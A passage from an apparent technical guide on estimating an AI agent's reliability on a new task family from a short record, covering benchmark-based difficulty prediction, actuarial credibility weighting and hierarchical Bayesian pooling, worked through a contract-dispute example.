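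With 200 questions, the estimates for the other agents missed the full score by 1.47 points on average, against 1.86 for 200 questions chosen at random. The error for the original agent was 1.40 points, so the difficulties worked almost as well for the other agents. The gain over random choice is modest, though, and it varied between the groups of agents. She and Lin also had data from only one organisation and one benchmark.

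The results for very small samples are closer to the contract-dispute problem. With 10 questions, the original agent's estimates were off by 7.6 points, compared with 10.5 for random choice. Another method picked each new question based on the agent's answers so far. When it used the Rasch model, it did slightly or substantially worse than random choice at every sample size up to 75 questions, presumably because the early estimates of ability were too poor to guide the choice. A version that allowed for several abilities beat random choice at every sample size.

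Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, combined other agents' records with a new agent's own results. They used four versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems, each with between 300 and 2,294 tasks and results from 14 to 70 agent configurations. Their method groups tasks that have identical patterns of passes and failures among the earlier agents, and assumes that the new agent has one unknown success rate for each group. Each new result changes the forecast for the rest of its group and the estimate of the agent's overall ability. After the new agent had attempted 10% of the tasks, the method's estimate of its full score was off by 0.7 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the version.

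Some of that accuracy came from choosing which tasks to run. Averaged over the four versions, the error was 1.7 points when the method chose the tasks and 3.1 points when it drew them at random. Simply averaging the results on a random 10% of tasks, without using the other agents' records, gave an error of 4.5 points. A deployer has to take disputes as they arrive, so the fairer comparison is 3.1 against 4.5. Doubling the number of random tasks would have achieved roughly the same improvement.

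A task's record was especially informative when every earlier agent had failed it. In SWE-bench Pro, a harder version, about 37% of the tasks were ones that no earlier agent had solved, and new agents solved only 2% of those. But the new agents could share base models with the earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether results on one kind of work predict results on another. Their method also needs many agents' results on the same tasks it is predicting, and few organisations will have those for supplier disputes.

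Chen and colleagues also tested a shortcut that used only tasks about half the earlier agents had solved. On SWE-bench Pro, this put the agents in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but the raw success rate on those tasks differed from the full benchmark score by 23 points on average. A buyer could therefore have used the shortcut to choose between agents, but a deployer would have got a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent fails.

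### Predicting difficulty when no agent has tried the task

For a new family, there may be no other agents to learn from. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to predict difficulty from the tasks themselves. They fitted the Rasch model to existing results and held the resulting difficulties constant. Then they described each task by a list of numbers, f, and fitted a linear formula, β̂ = w·f + b, to those difficulties, with a penalty on large weights w. For a new task, they calculated β̂, subtracted it from the agent's known ability and applied the logistic function.

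The numbers in f came from two sources. A language model graded each task on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to check the result and how much specialist knowledge it needs. An open-weight model converted the task's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The inputs included the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution.

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for the *scaffold*, the software around it. The difference in step 2 becomes θ_model + θ_scaffold − β. This lets them predict how a known model will do in a known scaffold even if nobody has tested the two together. It also links benchmarks that have no complete agents in common. The method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is entirely new.

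They used four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has human-checked problems from real Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder ones from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on the command line. In GSO, agents must speed up programs to at least 95% of the speed that an expert achieved.

They measured how well the method predicted success using *AUC*, the probability that it gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

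| Test | Baseline | Prediction from task features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark held out, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark held out, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

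In the first four rows, Ge and colleagues hid some of a benchmark's tasks and learned from the rest, using both kinds of feature. In the last two, they hid the whole benchmark and learned from the other three. Those two rows use only the language model's gradings, which did better than both kinds of feature combined. The baseline gives an agent the same chance of success on every task, based on its past success rate or, for a hidden benchmark, the past success rate of the language model it runs on. The upper bound comes from a model trained on all the results, including the hidden ones.

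The last two rows are the closest match to a new task family. On SWE-bench Pro, accuracy falls from 0.76 for new tasks in a familiar benchmark to 0.70 for tasks in an unfamiliar one, still well above the baseline's 0.57. But the baseline is weak by design. It accounts for how strong each agent is but not how hard each task is, so beating it shows only that the features carry some information about difficulty.

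AUC also has a drawback for anyone setting an autonomy level, because it measures only the order of the predictions. It could be the same even if every predicted chance of success were far too high. A score of 0.70 therefore suggests that the method could help sort disputes into easier and harder ones, but it doesn't show whether the agent will succeed on 90% of them or 70%.

The inputs may also be a problem, because a benchmark comes with a reference solution, whereas nobody has the correct settlement of a dispute when it arrives. Leaving the solution out barely lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro (0.748 against 0.750, using only the gradings) but lowered it more on GSO (0.728 against 0.774). An organisation with no such model can still record the minutes a clerk spends on each dispute and use them to estimate difficulty. Ge and colleagues cite work showing that a task's difficulty rises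 linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it.

Adding separate ability estimates for the model and the scaffold predicted results well for untested pairings of known models and scaffolds. AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the upper bounds of 0.949 and 0.935. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

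They then measured how many tasks this prior knowledge saves. For 30 untested pairings on SWE-bench Verified, they started from the predicted ability and updated it after each result. Before the first task, the estimate was off by 0.79 units on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, an error of that size means an estimate of 80% or 95%. Estimates that started from almost no knowledge took about 10 randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate. By about 40 tasks, the difference between the two approaches had disappeared.

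With a record of 12 disputes, prior knowledge this good would therefore be worth almost as much as the record. But Ge and colleagues had the best conditions for forming a prior, because other agents with the same model or the same scaffold had already attempted the same benchmark. For a task family that no agent has tried, the prior should be worth fewer than 10 observed tasks.

### Public benchmarks

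Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories.

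These figures probably overstate what a deployer can predict. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test, so comparing models across many years produces high correlations even where current models have different strengths. Epoch AI makes this point about its own results. An organisation usually chooses among a few recent models, whose general scores are closer together and therefore predict much less.

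Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, inferring each benchmark's difficulty from models' overlapping results, much as item response theory does for tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single general dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, and that a smaller pattern remains, which Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. The variation outside the general dimension can determine which model is better for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

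Epoch AI has also compared models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had similar index scores, led with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, although the two roughly tied at the top of the index. A set of tasks as small as the first round's cannot measure such a gap precisely, but a tie on a general index is weak evidence of a tie on particular work.

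The 65% is the share of grading criteria that the output met, not a success rate. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. The leading models completed none of the tasks correctly, though the choice of tasks lowers that result somewhat, since Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right. A published "65%" can mean anything from a partly finished job to a job done correctly two times in three, so an organisation has to find out which before comparing it with its own 90%.

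The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needed judgment. A high coding score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will handle contract disputes, where it may have to decide whether a delay was reasonable.

Results on real work can also be too dissimilar to use. The Remote Labor Index counts how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional did, which is much closer to a true success rate. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 did this on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. Newer models have since scored much higher. But the projects include architecture, 3D design, video and audio, and there is no obvious way to convert a success rate on those into one for supplier disputes. Under the actuaries'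 similarity rule, the organisation should leave these results out of its estimate.

### Developers' reported scores

Developers' own scores have all the problems of public benchmarks, and the developer also chooses the tests, the settings and the models for comparison. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes a recent example. OpenAI's charts showed GPT-6 Astra ahead almost everywhere, while Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices. Neither developer had compared its model with the other's latest. Anthropic used an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI mostly used its own previous one.

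Even an accurate score may hold only for the developer's own software, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Independent benchmarks can be faulty too. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, Epoch AI judged one of four newly reviewed benchmarks sound and the other three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

### Ranking the sources

The table puts the sources in order of how well they have predicted results in practice, and adds Boor's other criteria.

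| Source, best first | Accuracy shown so far | Bias | Independence from the 12 disputes | Availability and ease | Link to the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents on the same tasks | Average error of 3.1 points after a random 10% of tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Small after adjusting for ability | Good, unless the same grader judged both | Rare; needs shared records and a fitted model | Direct |
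| Same agent on other families | Average miss of 6.5 points in the running example; skill carries over in part (Mehta and colleagues) | Unknown size and direction | Good, apart from shared grading errors | Already in the log; a simple average | Strong if the task features match |
| Difficulty predicted from task features | AUC of 0.70 to 0.74 on an unfamiliar benchmark (Ge and colleagues) | Untested for the average success rate | Good | Needs many agents' results and a fitted formula | Indirect, through the features |
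| Public benchmarks | Median rank correlation of 0.68 between categories (Epoch AI) | Can be very large | Good | Free and easy | Usually weak |
| Developers' reported scores | No better than the benchmarks behind them | Likely to favour the developer | Good | Free and easy | Usually weak |

The accuracy figures can't be compared directly, because the 3.1 points include the new agent's own results on at least 30 tasks, while the 6.5 points use none. The 6.5 points also come from an invented example, which each organisation should replace with its own calculation. Without the agent's own results, the estimate for an agent with a 90% success rate would be off by 5 to 10 points even under the good conditions in Ge and colleagues' test, which is no better than estimates from the old families here. Other agents' records come first because researchers have checked them against thousands of real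 outcomes and they make each new result more informative.

Public benchmarks and developers' scores are useful for deciding which models to try, but they should not be used as success rates in the estimate unless the benchmark's tasks closely resemble the organisation's own. The back-office organisation has no dispute results from another agent, so its best related evidence is the 90% average of Families A to E, with a typical error of about 7 points. It still has to decide how much weight to give that average against the 12 successes.

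## Weighting the agent's own record against related evidence

Insurers use *credibility theory* to set premiums for customers with few claims. It takes a weighted average of the customer's own record and the record of similar customers. For the agent, the formula is:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × collective mean

The *collective mean* is the average of the related families, here 90%. The *credibility weight*, Z, is the share of the estimate that comes from the target family's own record. It runs from 0 (complete pooling) to 1 (no pooling). Actuaries have two main rules for choosing Z.

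### The square-root rule

The older rule, *limited fluctuation*, starts by asking how large a record must be before an actuary can rely on it alone. As Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, explain, the actuary first decides how close the observed rate should be to the true one, and how often. A common choice is within 5% of it, 90% of the time. The number of cases needed to achieve that is the *full-credibility standard*, F. For insurance claims that arrive independently at a steady rate, it is 1,082 claims. A record of at least F cases gets Z = 1, and a smaller one gets:

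Z = √(n / F)

The rule uses a square root because the random error in an observed rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Multiplying a small record's rate by √(n/F) reduces its random swings to the size they would have in a record of F cases, which limits how far chance in the agent's own record can move the estimate.

The weight depends on whether the actuary measures the agent's success rate or its failure rate. If the true success rate is 90%, estimating it to within 5% means getting within 4.5 percentage points, which takes about 120 tasks. Twelve disputes then get a weight of √(12/120), or 0.32. Estimating the 10% failure rate to within 5% means getting within half a percentage point, which takes about 9,700 tasks, so the same 12 disputes get a weight of only 0.04.

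The square-root rule also gives the same Z however much success rates differ between families. If the agent had exactly the same success rate in every family, the 12 disputes should get no weight, because the thousand older results would measure that rate far better. But the older results would be weak evidence about disputes if success rates varied widely.

### Bühlmann's rule

In 1967, the actuary Hans Bühlmann proposed choosing the Z that minimizes the estimate's average squared error. A full Bayesian calculation was generally intractable, as *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) explains, so he looked for the best estimate of this linear form.

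The derivation is short. Pick a family at random and let p be its true success rate, X its observed rate in n tasks, and M the collective mean. Two variances matter:

- The **within-family variance**, W, is the scatter of single outcomes around their family's true rate, averaged over families. Over n independent tasks, X varies around p with variance W/n.
- The **between-family variance**, B, is the scatter of the families' true rates around M.

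The error of the estimate is:

ZX + (1 − Z)M − p = Z(X − p) + (1 − Z)(M − p)

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages out to zero, because X is on average equal to p whatever p happens to be. That leaves:

average squared error = Z² · W/n + (1 − Z)² · B

This is a parabola in Z. Its slope is 2Z · W/n − 2(1 − Z) · B, which is zero when:

Z = B / (B + W/n) = n / (n + K), where K = W/B

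The *credibility constant*, K, is the number of own tasks at which the own record and the collective mean get equal weight (Z = 1/2 when n = K). Noisy outcomes raise K, and large differences between families lower it. Unlike the square-root rule, this one gives the same weight whether the organisation counts successes or failures, because both have the same variances, and it always keeps Z below 1.

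The formula is now used well beyond insurance. For example, *PEBS* (2026) uses the same weight to combine one annotator's ratings with those of all annotators when calibrating reward models, which score language models' outputs during training.

### The contract disputes, line by line

Bühlmann's rule needs only W and B, and the organisation can estimate both from Families A to E. The method follows *Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005).

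1. **Within-family variance.** A single success-or-failure outcome has variance p(1 − p). For the five families, that is 0.0291, 0.0736, 0.0564, 0.1056 and 0.1659, which average 0.0861. Multiplying by 200/199 corrects for having estimated each rate from the same 200 tasks, and gives W = 0.0866.
2. **Scatter of the observed rates.** The five rates differ from 90% by 7, 2, 4, −2 and −11 points. The squared differences add up to 0.0194. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of families, gives 0.00485.
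3. **Between-family variance.** Some of that scatter is chance, since even families with identical true rates would have different results over 200 tasks. The chance part is 0.0866/200, or about 0.0004. Subtracting it leaves B = 0.0044, a standard deviation of 6.6 points.
4. **Credibility constant.** K = W/B, or about 19.6, which rounds to 20.
5. **Credibility weight.** Z = 12 / (12 + 20) = 0.375.
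6. **Estimate.** 0.375 × 100% + 0.625 × 90% = 93.75%.

If the agent had succeeded on only 9 of the 12 disputes, Z would be the same and the estimate would be 0.375 × 75% + 0.625 × 90%, or 84.4%.

In effect, the formula adds 20 imaginary tasks, 18 of them successful, to the agent's record, since (18 + 12) / (20 + 12) is also 93.75%. A Bayesian calculation with a Beta(18, 2) prior gives the same result. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter, calls such a match *exact credibility*.

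The estimate has a typical error of about 5.2 points, according to the squared-error formula. The 12 disputes alone have a typical error of 8.5 points and the collective mean 6.6. (The 5.5 points given earlier for the combined error came from rounded figures that still included the chance part of the scatter.)

The organisation should not calculate the within-family variance from the disputes. With 12 successes in 12 tasks, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so K would be zero, Z would be 1 and the estimate would be 100%. Step 3 can fail in the opposite direction. If the families' rates differ by less than chance would produce, the subtraction gives a negative number. Because the data then contain no evidence that the families differ, Dean sets B to zero, which makes Z zero.

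The calculation also treats the collective mean as exact, although an average of five families is typically off by about 3 points. Allowing for this error makes the related evidence slightly less reliable, which raises Z to 0.43 and the estimate to 94.3%. The change is small enough to ignore here but would matter with only two or three families.

### Records of different sizes

Few organisations will have exactly 200 tasks in every family. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to unequal records in 1970. Each family gets its own weight, nᵢ/(nᵢ + K), with the same K for all. If family i has nᵢ tasks and an observed rate pᵢ, and there are R families with N tasks and an overall success rate p̄, the two variances are:

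W = Σ nᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (N − R)

B = [Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² − (R − 1)W] / (N − Σ nᵢ²/N)

With 200 tasks in each family, these formulas give the same answers as before. If Families A to E instead had 400, 300, 150, 50 and 100 tasks, with the same success rates, W would be 0.0644, B would be 0.0035 and K would be about 18. The disputes would then get nearly the same weight as before.

Weighting each family's rate by its own nᵢ/(nᵢ + K) gives a collective mean of 90.3%. Pooling all 1,000 tasks would now give 92.8%, but this gives too much weight to Families A and B, which supply 70% of the tasks. A dispute is not more likely to resemble invoice matching just because the agent has matched a lot of invoices. With the nᵢ/(nᵢ + K) weights, a family with 400 tasks counts for only slightly more than one with 100, because both have enough tasks to estimate their rates well and each is still only one family.

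### How uncertain K is

B is the least certain number in the calculation because it comes from only five success rates. Treating the families' rates as normally distributed gives a range for it. The ratio of the sum of squared differences, 0.0194, to the true variance of the observed rates then follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so it falls between 0.48 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. This gives a 95% range for the variance of 0.0017 to 0.040. Subtracting the part due to chance gives the range for B, and dividing W by B gives a K between roughly 2 and 66, and so a Z between about 0.15 and 0.85.

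| K | Z after 12 disputes | Estimate after 12 of 12 | Estimate after 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.85 | 98.5% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 0.375 | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| 40 | 0.23 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| 66 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 87.7% |

The normal approximation probably puts the low end of the range too low. A K of 2.2 would require success rates with a standard deviation of 20 points around a mean of 90%, which is hard to get when no rate can exceed 100%. Still, a K of 10 and a K of 40 are both consistent with the data.

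Family E has a large influence on the result. Without it, K would be about 61 and the collective mean 92.75%. The estimate after 12 of 12 would barely change, at 93.9%, because the higher mean would make up for the lower weight on the agent's own record. But the estimate after 9 of 12 would rise from 84.4% to 89.8%. Family E's influence is not a reason to drop it, because it is the organisation's only evidence that the agent can do much worse on some kinds of work.

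Moderate errors in K have a limited effect. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) shows that if the estimated K is T times the correct one, Z is wrong by at most |T − 1| / (1 + √T)², and the average squared error rises by at most a fraction (T − 1)² / (4T). If K is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, Z is off by at most 17 percentage points and the squared error increases by at most 12.5%. For a factor of three, the limits are 27 points and 33%. The squared error rises slowly near the correct Z because it is a parabola in Z, which is nearly flat at its lowest point.

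The range from 2 to 66 is much wider than a factor of two. If K is 66, using 20 does little harm: the typical error is 3.9 points instead of the best possible 3.3. But if K is 2.2, using 20 gives a typical error of 12.8 points instead of 7.8, which is worse than the 8.5 points from ignoring the related evidence. Overestimating how alike families are therefore adds more error than underestimating it.

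Five families are too few to determine K reliably, so an organisation may want a second way to choose it. Dean mentions picking the value that would have worked best in the past. The organisation could take the first 12 tasks in each old family, combine their success rate with the average of the other four families, and compare the estimate with the success rate on the remaining 188 tasks. It could repeat this for several values of K and keep the one with the smallest total squared error. This gives only five comparisons for each K, but it tests the formula on the problem the organisation faces now, including any tendency for early tasks to be unusually easy.

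Mahler also found that the square-root rule comes closest to Bühlmann's when the full-credibility standard is about eight times K. At that ratio, its squared error is never more than 12.5% above the minimum. If K is 20, the standard is 160 tasks, and the square-root rule gives the 12 disputes a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.375 under Bühlmann's rule. Its squared error is then about 4% above the minimum.

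The translation can also be used in reverse to check informal policies. A team that trusts a new family's record completely after 30 tasks is acting as if K were about 4. That would be reasonable only if the standard deviation of the agent's success rates across families were about 15 points, more than twice the estimate for Families A to E.

### Evidence that shrinkage works

Pulling each estimate toward a common mean is called *shrinkage*. The best-known demonstration, in Efron and Morris's *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), uses the same baseball data as the Stan tutorial. Efron and Morris predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the season by giving a weight of 0.21 to his average over his first 45 at-bats and 0.79 to the average of all 18 players. Their method needed no other information about the players.

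They measured the errors on a transformed scale, on which chance alone contributes a squared error of about 1 per player. The players' own averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 that chance would produce. That was 3.5 times the shrunken estimates' total of 5.01. The shrunken estimates were also closer to the truth than the players' own averages for 15 of the 18 players.

A weight of 0.21 after 45 at-bats corresponds to a K of about 170, far higher than the agent's 20. Relative to the luck in each trial, major-league batters differ much less from one another than the agent's task families do. The 12 disputes should therefore get more weight than the 45 at-bats did, and shrinkage should improve the agent's estimates less than it improved the batters'.

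Efron and Morris also applied shrinkage to records of unequal size, using rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate had 29% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5%. The next city had 21% more than expected, with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. The example shows how shrinkage can reverse a ranking with small samples at the top, but it can't show which estimates were better because nobody knew the true rates.

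There is less direct evidence for AI agents. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a success record for each of an agent's reusable instructions and uses it to decide when to revise or retire them. Wu, Yang and colleagues, who built it, compared a version using raw success rates with one using rates shrunk toward 50%, on 40 financial-reasoning tasks. In their own agent software, the version using shrunk rates completed 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the version using raw rates completed 15 and 18. In another developer's software, both versions completed 21 tasks with one model, and with the other the shrunk-rate version completed 26 and the raw-rate version 23. The experiment tested whether shrinkage led to better decisions about instructions, not whether it gave more accurate estimates of success rates. Many of the raw-rate runs in their own software ended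 without a valid output, so the large gap there may have little to do with estimation.

### The cost to unusual families

Shrinkage reduces the total error across a group, but it can increase the error for an exceptional member. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, who was already known as an outstanding hitter. Their shrunken estimate for him was 29%, which made him look only a little better than the other hitters and missed his later 35% by slightly more than his early 40% did.

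For a deployer, the dangerous case is a family that is much harder than the others, because shrinkage makes the agent look better at it than it is. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the error at a fixed true rate. With the equivalent of a imaginary successes among K imaginary tasks, the average squared error after n real tasks is:

[n · p(1 − p) + (a − Kp)²] / (K + n)²

The first term comes from chance and the second from pulling the estimate toward the wrong place. Setting a = 18, K = 20 and n = 12 gives the following results for contract disputes:

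| True success rate on disputes | Typical error, own record only | Typical error, weighted estimate | Average weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.9 points | 4.7 points | 92.6% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 3.2 points | 90.0% |
| 79% | 11.8 points | 8.2 points | 85.9% |
| 70% | 13.2 points | 13.4 points | 82.5% |
| 60% | 14.1 points | 19.5 points | 78.8% |

The weighted estimate is more accurate than one based on the 12 disputes alone if the true rate is between about 70% and 97%, a range that covers all five existing families. Outside that range, it is less accurate. For example, if the agent's true success rate on disputes were only 60%, the weighted estimate would average almost 79%, so the organisation would expect about half as many failures as it would get.

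Efron and Morris's remedy was to limit how far shrinkage can move any player's estimate from his own record. A limit of 0.68 standard errors cut the largest possible risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where an unshrunken average has a risk of 1, and kept 80% of the overall reduction in risk. It also raised Clemente's estimate to 35%, which was almost exactly right.

A cautious deployer could apply a similar limit only when the agent's own record is worse than the collective mean. After 9 successes in 12 disputes, 0.68 standard errors is about 5.8 points, so the estimate could rise from 75% to at most 80.8% instead of 84.4%. The 0.68 came from a group of 18 players, so it is only a starting point for five families. The limit also has no effect on a perfect record, which an agent can get by luck even in a hard family.

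### What the formula assumes

The formula counts 12 disputes as 12 separate pieces of evidence, which is right only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose they had come from three suppliers, with four disputes each and a correlation of 0.5 between disputes with the same supplier. By the formula used earlier for repeat runs, they would count as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 4.8, independent disputes. Z would fall to 0.19 and the estimate to 91.9%. The 12 disputes in the log involved 12 different suppliers, but their outcomes could still share a cause, such as a month in which the delivery log happened to be complete. More disputes from that month would not reveal the problem, so 12 disputes spread over several months are better evidence than 12 from one.

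The number of tasks must not depend on the results either. If a manager ends the trial as soon as the agent has a good run, the record will tend to make the agent look better than it is. Setting the number of disputes or the end date in advance avoids this.

As the record grows, Z approaches 1 and the related evidence loses nearly all its weight. That makes sense only if future disputes will be like past ones. Some differences between families may be temporary, for example because one family has a backlog of unusually simple cases. If a quarter of the between-family variance were temporary, the family's own record should never get a weight above 0.75, however long it is. K can also become outdated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that changing either the agent or the mix of tasks can change how success probabilities are spread, so an organisation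 should estimate K again for a new configuration.

The most serious assumption is that disputes belong with Families A to E, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests they are easier or harder. Short track records often come from unusual work, for which good comparisons are also hard to find. If the organisation thought disputes were more like Families D and E, which average 83.5%, the same Z would give an estimate of 89.7% instead of 93.75%. Choosing a different comparison group can therefore matter as much as doubling or halving K.

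A straight-line formula can also change an estimate too little after a revealing result. Mahler and Dean illustrate this with a bag of 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. If someone picks a die at random and rolls an 8, the die must have eight sides, so the expected value of its next roll is 4.5, but the credibility formula gives 3.87. Similarly, a single failed dispute might reveal that the agent cannot open amended contracts. The formula would count it as one failure among 12, but the organisation should instead assess those disputes separately or fix the access.

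### When the formula is enough

A weighted average of two weak sources can still be imprecise. In *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021) revised the square-root rule to allow for errors in the collective mean as well as in the individual's own record. They require each source's error, multiplied by its weight, to stay within a set limit with high probability. Sometimes no weight Z satisfies both conditions, an outcome they call "no credibility".

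A version of their test can be applied to the disputes. The agent's own record has a typical error of 8.5 points, and the collective mean has a typical error of 7.3 points once its own uncertainty is included. Keeping each weighted error within 10 points 95% of the time requires a Z between 0.31 and 0.60, and 0.375 is in that range. Keeping each within 5 points would require a Z both below 0.30 and above 0.65, which is impossible, so an organisation that needs that much precision has to collect more disputes.

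The formula is enough when the organisation needs only an expected number of failures and would make the same decision for any plausible K. For example, it may be deciding how many staff it needs to correct the agent's mistakes. After 12 successes in 12 disputes, it should expect about 6 failures in the next 100, or between 2 and 9 depending on which K in the table it uses. If its staff can handle 9, it doesn't need a more precise estimate of K.

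When a decision depends on how likely the success rate is to fall below some minimum, the organisation needs a full posterior distribution that also allows for the uncertainty in K. For example, if it requires 90%, an estimate of 93.75% with a typical error of 5.2 points leaves a substantial chance that the agent falls short, but those two figures aren't enough to calculate that chance.

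## Pooling task families with a hierarchical Bayesian model

The credibility formula estimates the agent's success rate on contract disputes at 93.75%, but an organisation that requires 90% also needs to know how likely the true rate is to be below that. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates all the task families' success rates together and pulls each one toward the common average, most strongly for families with little data. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The model produces a posterior distribution for each family's success rate, which gives the probability that the true rate is below 90% or any other chosen minimum.

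### The model

The model has three levels:

1. **Outcomes, given a family's rate.** Family i has nᵢ tasks and a true success rate pᵢ, so its number of successes, sᵢ, follows a binomial distribution: sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ).
2. **Family rates, given a common distribution.** Each family's rate is a draw from the same Beta distribution: pᵢ ~ Beta(a, b).
3. **Priors on the common distribution.** Nobody knows a and b either, so they need priors of their own. It is easier to think about the average family's rate, M = a/(a + b), and the sum a + b, which is larger when families are more alike.

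Drawing every family's rate from one distribution assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a higher rate for one family than for another.

Levels 1 and 2 together make up the *beta-binomial* model, which medical statisticians use for much the same purpose. For example, *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* applies it to a trial with five subgroups of patients.

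If a and b are known, s successes in n tasks turn the Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a + s, b + n − s). Its mean is (a + s)/(a + b + n), which can be rearranged as:

posterior mean = [n / (n + a + b)] × s/n + [(a + b) / (n + a + b)] × M

This is the credibility formula with K = a + b. Bühlmann defined K as W/B, the ratio of within-family to between-family variance. For a Beta distribution, W is ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)] and B is W / (a + b), so K is a + b.

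### The contract disputes with a pooled prior

Families A to E gave an average of 90% and a K of about 20, so the pooled prior for disputes is Beta(18, 2). When the second parameter is 2, the chance that the true rate is below x has a simple formula:

P(p < x) = xᵃ⁺¹ + (a + 1)(1 − x)xᵃ

With a = 18 and x = 0.9, this gives 0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸, or 42%. Twelve successes raise a to 30, and the chance falls to 17%.

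| Chance that the true rate is | Pooled prior, before any disputes | Pooled prior, after 12 of 12 | Flat prior, after 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 90% | 42% | 17% | 25% |
| below 80% | 8% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

After the 12 successes, the organisation can be 95% sure that the rate is above about 86%, compared with 79% under a flat prior. The chance of a rate below 90% is now 17%, but if the agent had failed just one of the 12 disputes, it would be 39%, almost as high as before them.

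### How much borrowing helps

The benefit of pooling depends on how high a success rate the organisation wants to confirm. The next table gives the number of disputes the agent must complete without a failure before the organisation can be 95% sure that the true rate exceeds each level.

| Rate to exceed | Pooled prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 8 |
| 80% | 3 | 13 |
| 85% | 11 | 18 |
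| 90% | 27 | 28 |
| 95% | 74 | 58 |

Borrowing from the old families reduces the number of tasks needed to support a reliability claim by ten at 80% and by one at 90%, but increases it by 16 at 95%. The old families are good evidence that the agent is not terrible at disputes, since its success rate is at least 88% in four of the five and 79% in the worst. They are no evidence that it is better at disputes than its average, and they count against a claim above that average, because the agent fails about one task in ten in a typical family.

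A Beta(18, 2) prior acts like 18 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures, which is 17 more successes and one more failure than the flat Beta(1, 1). The extra successes matter most at 80%, but at 95% the extra failure matters more, and the agent needs a long run of real successes to outweigh it.

An organisation that needs a success rate well above the agent's record on other kinds of task should therefore plan to collect evidence from the new work itself. Refining the hierarchical model will not help much.

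### Family features and nested levels

The beta-binomial form has no place for what the organisation knows about a family in advance. A logistic form does:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + β·xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

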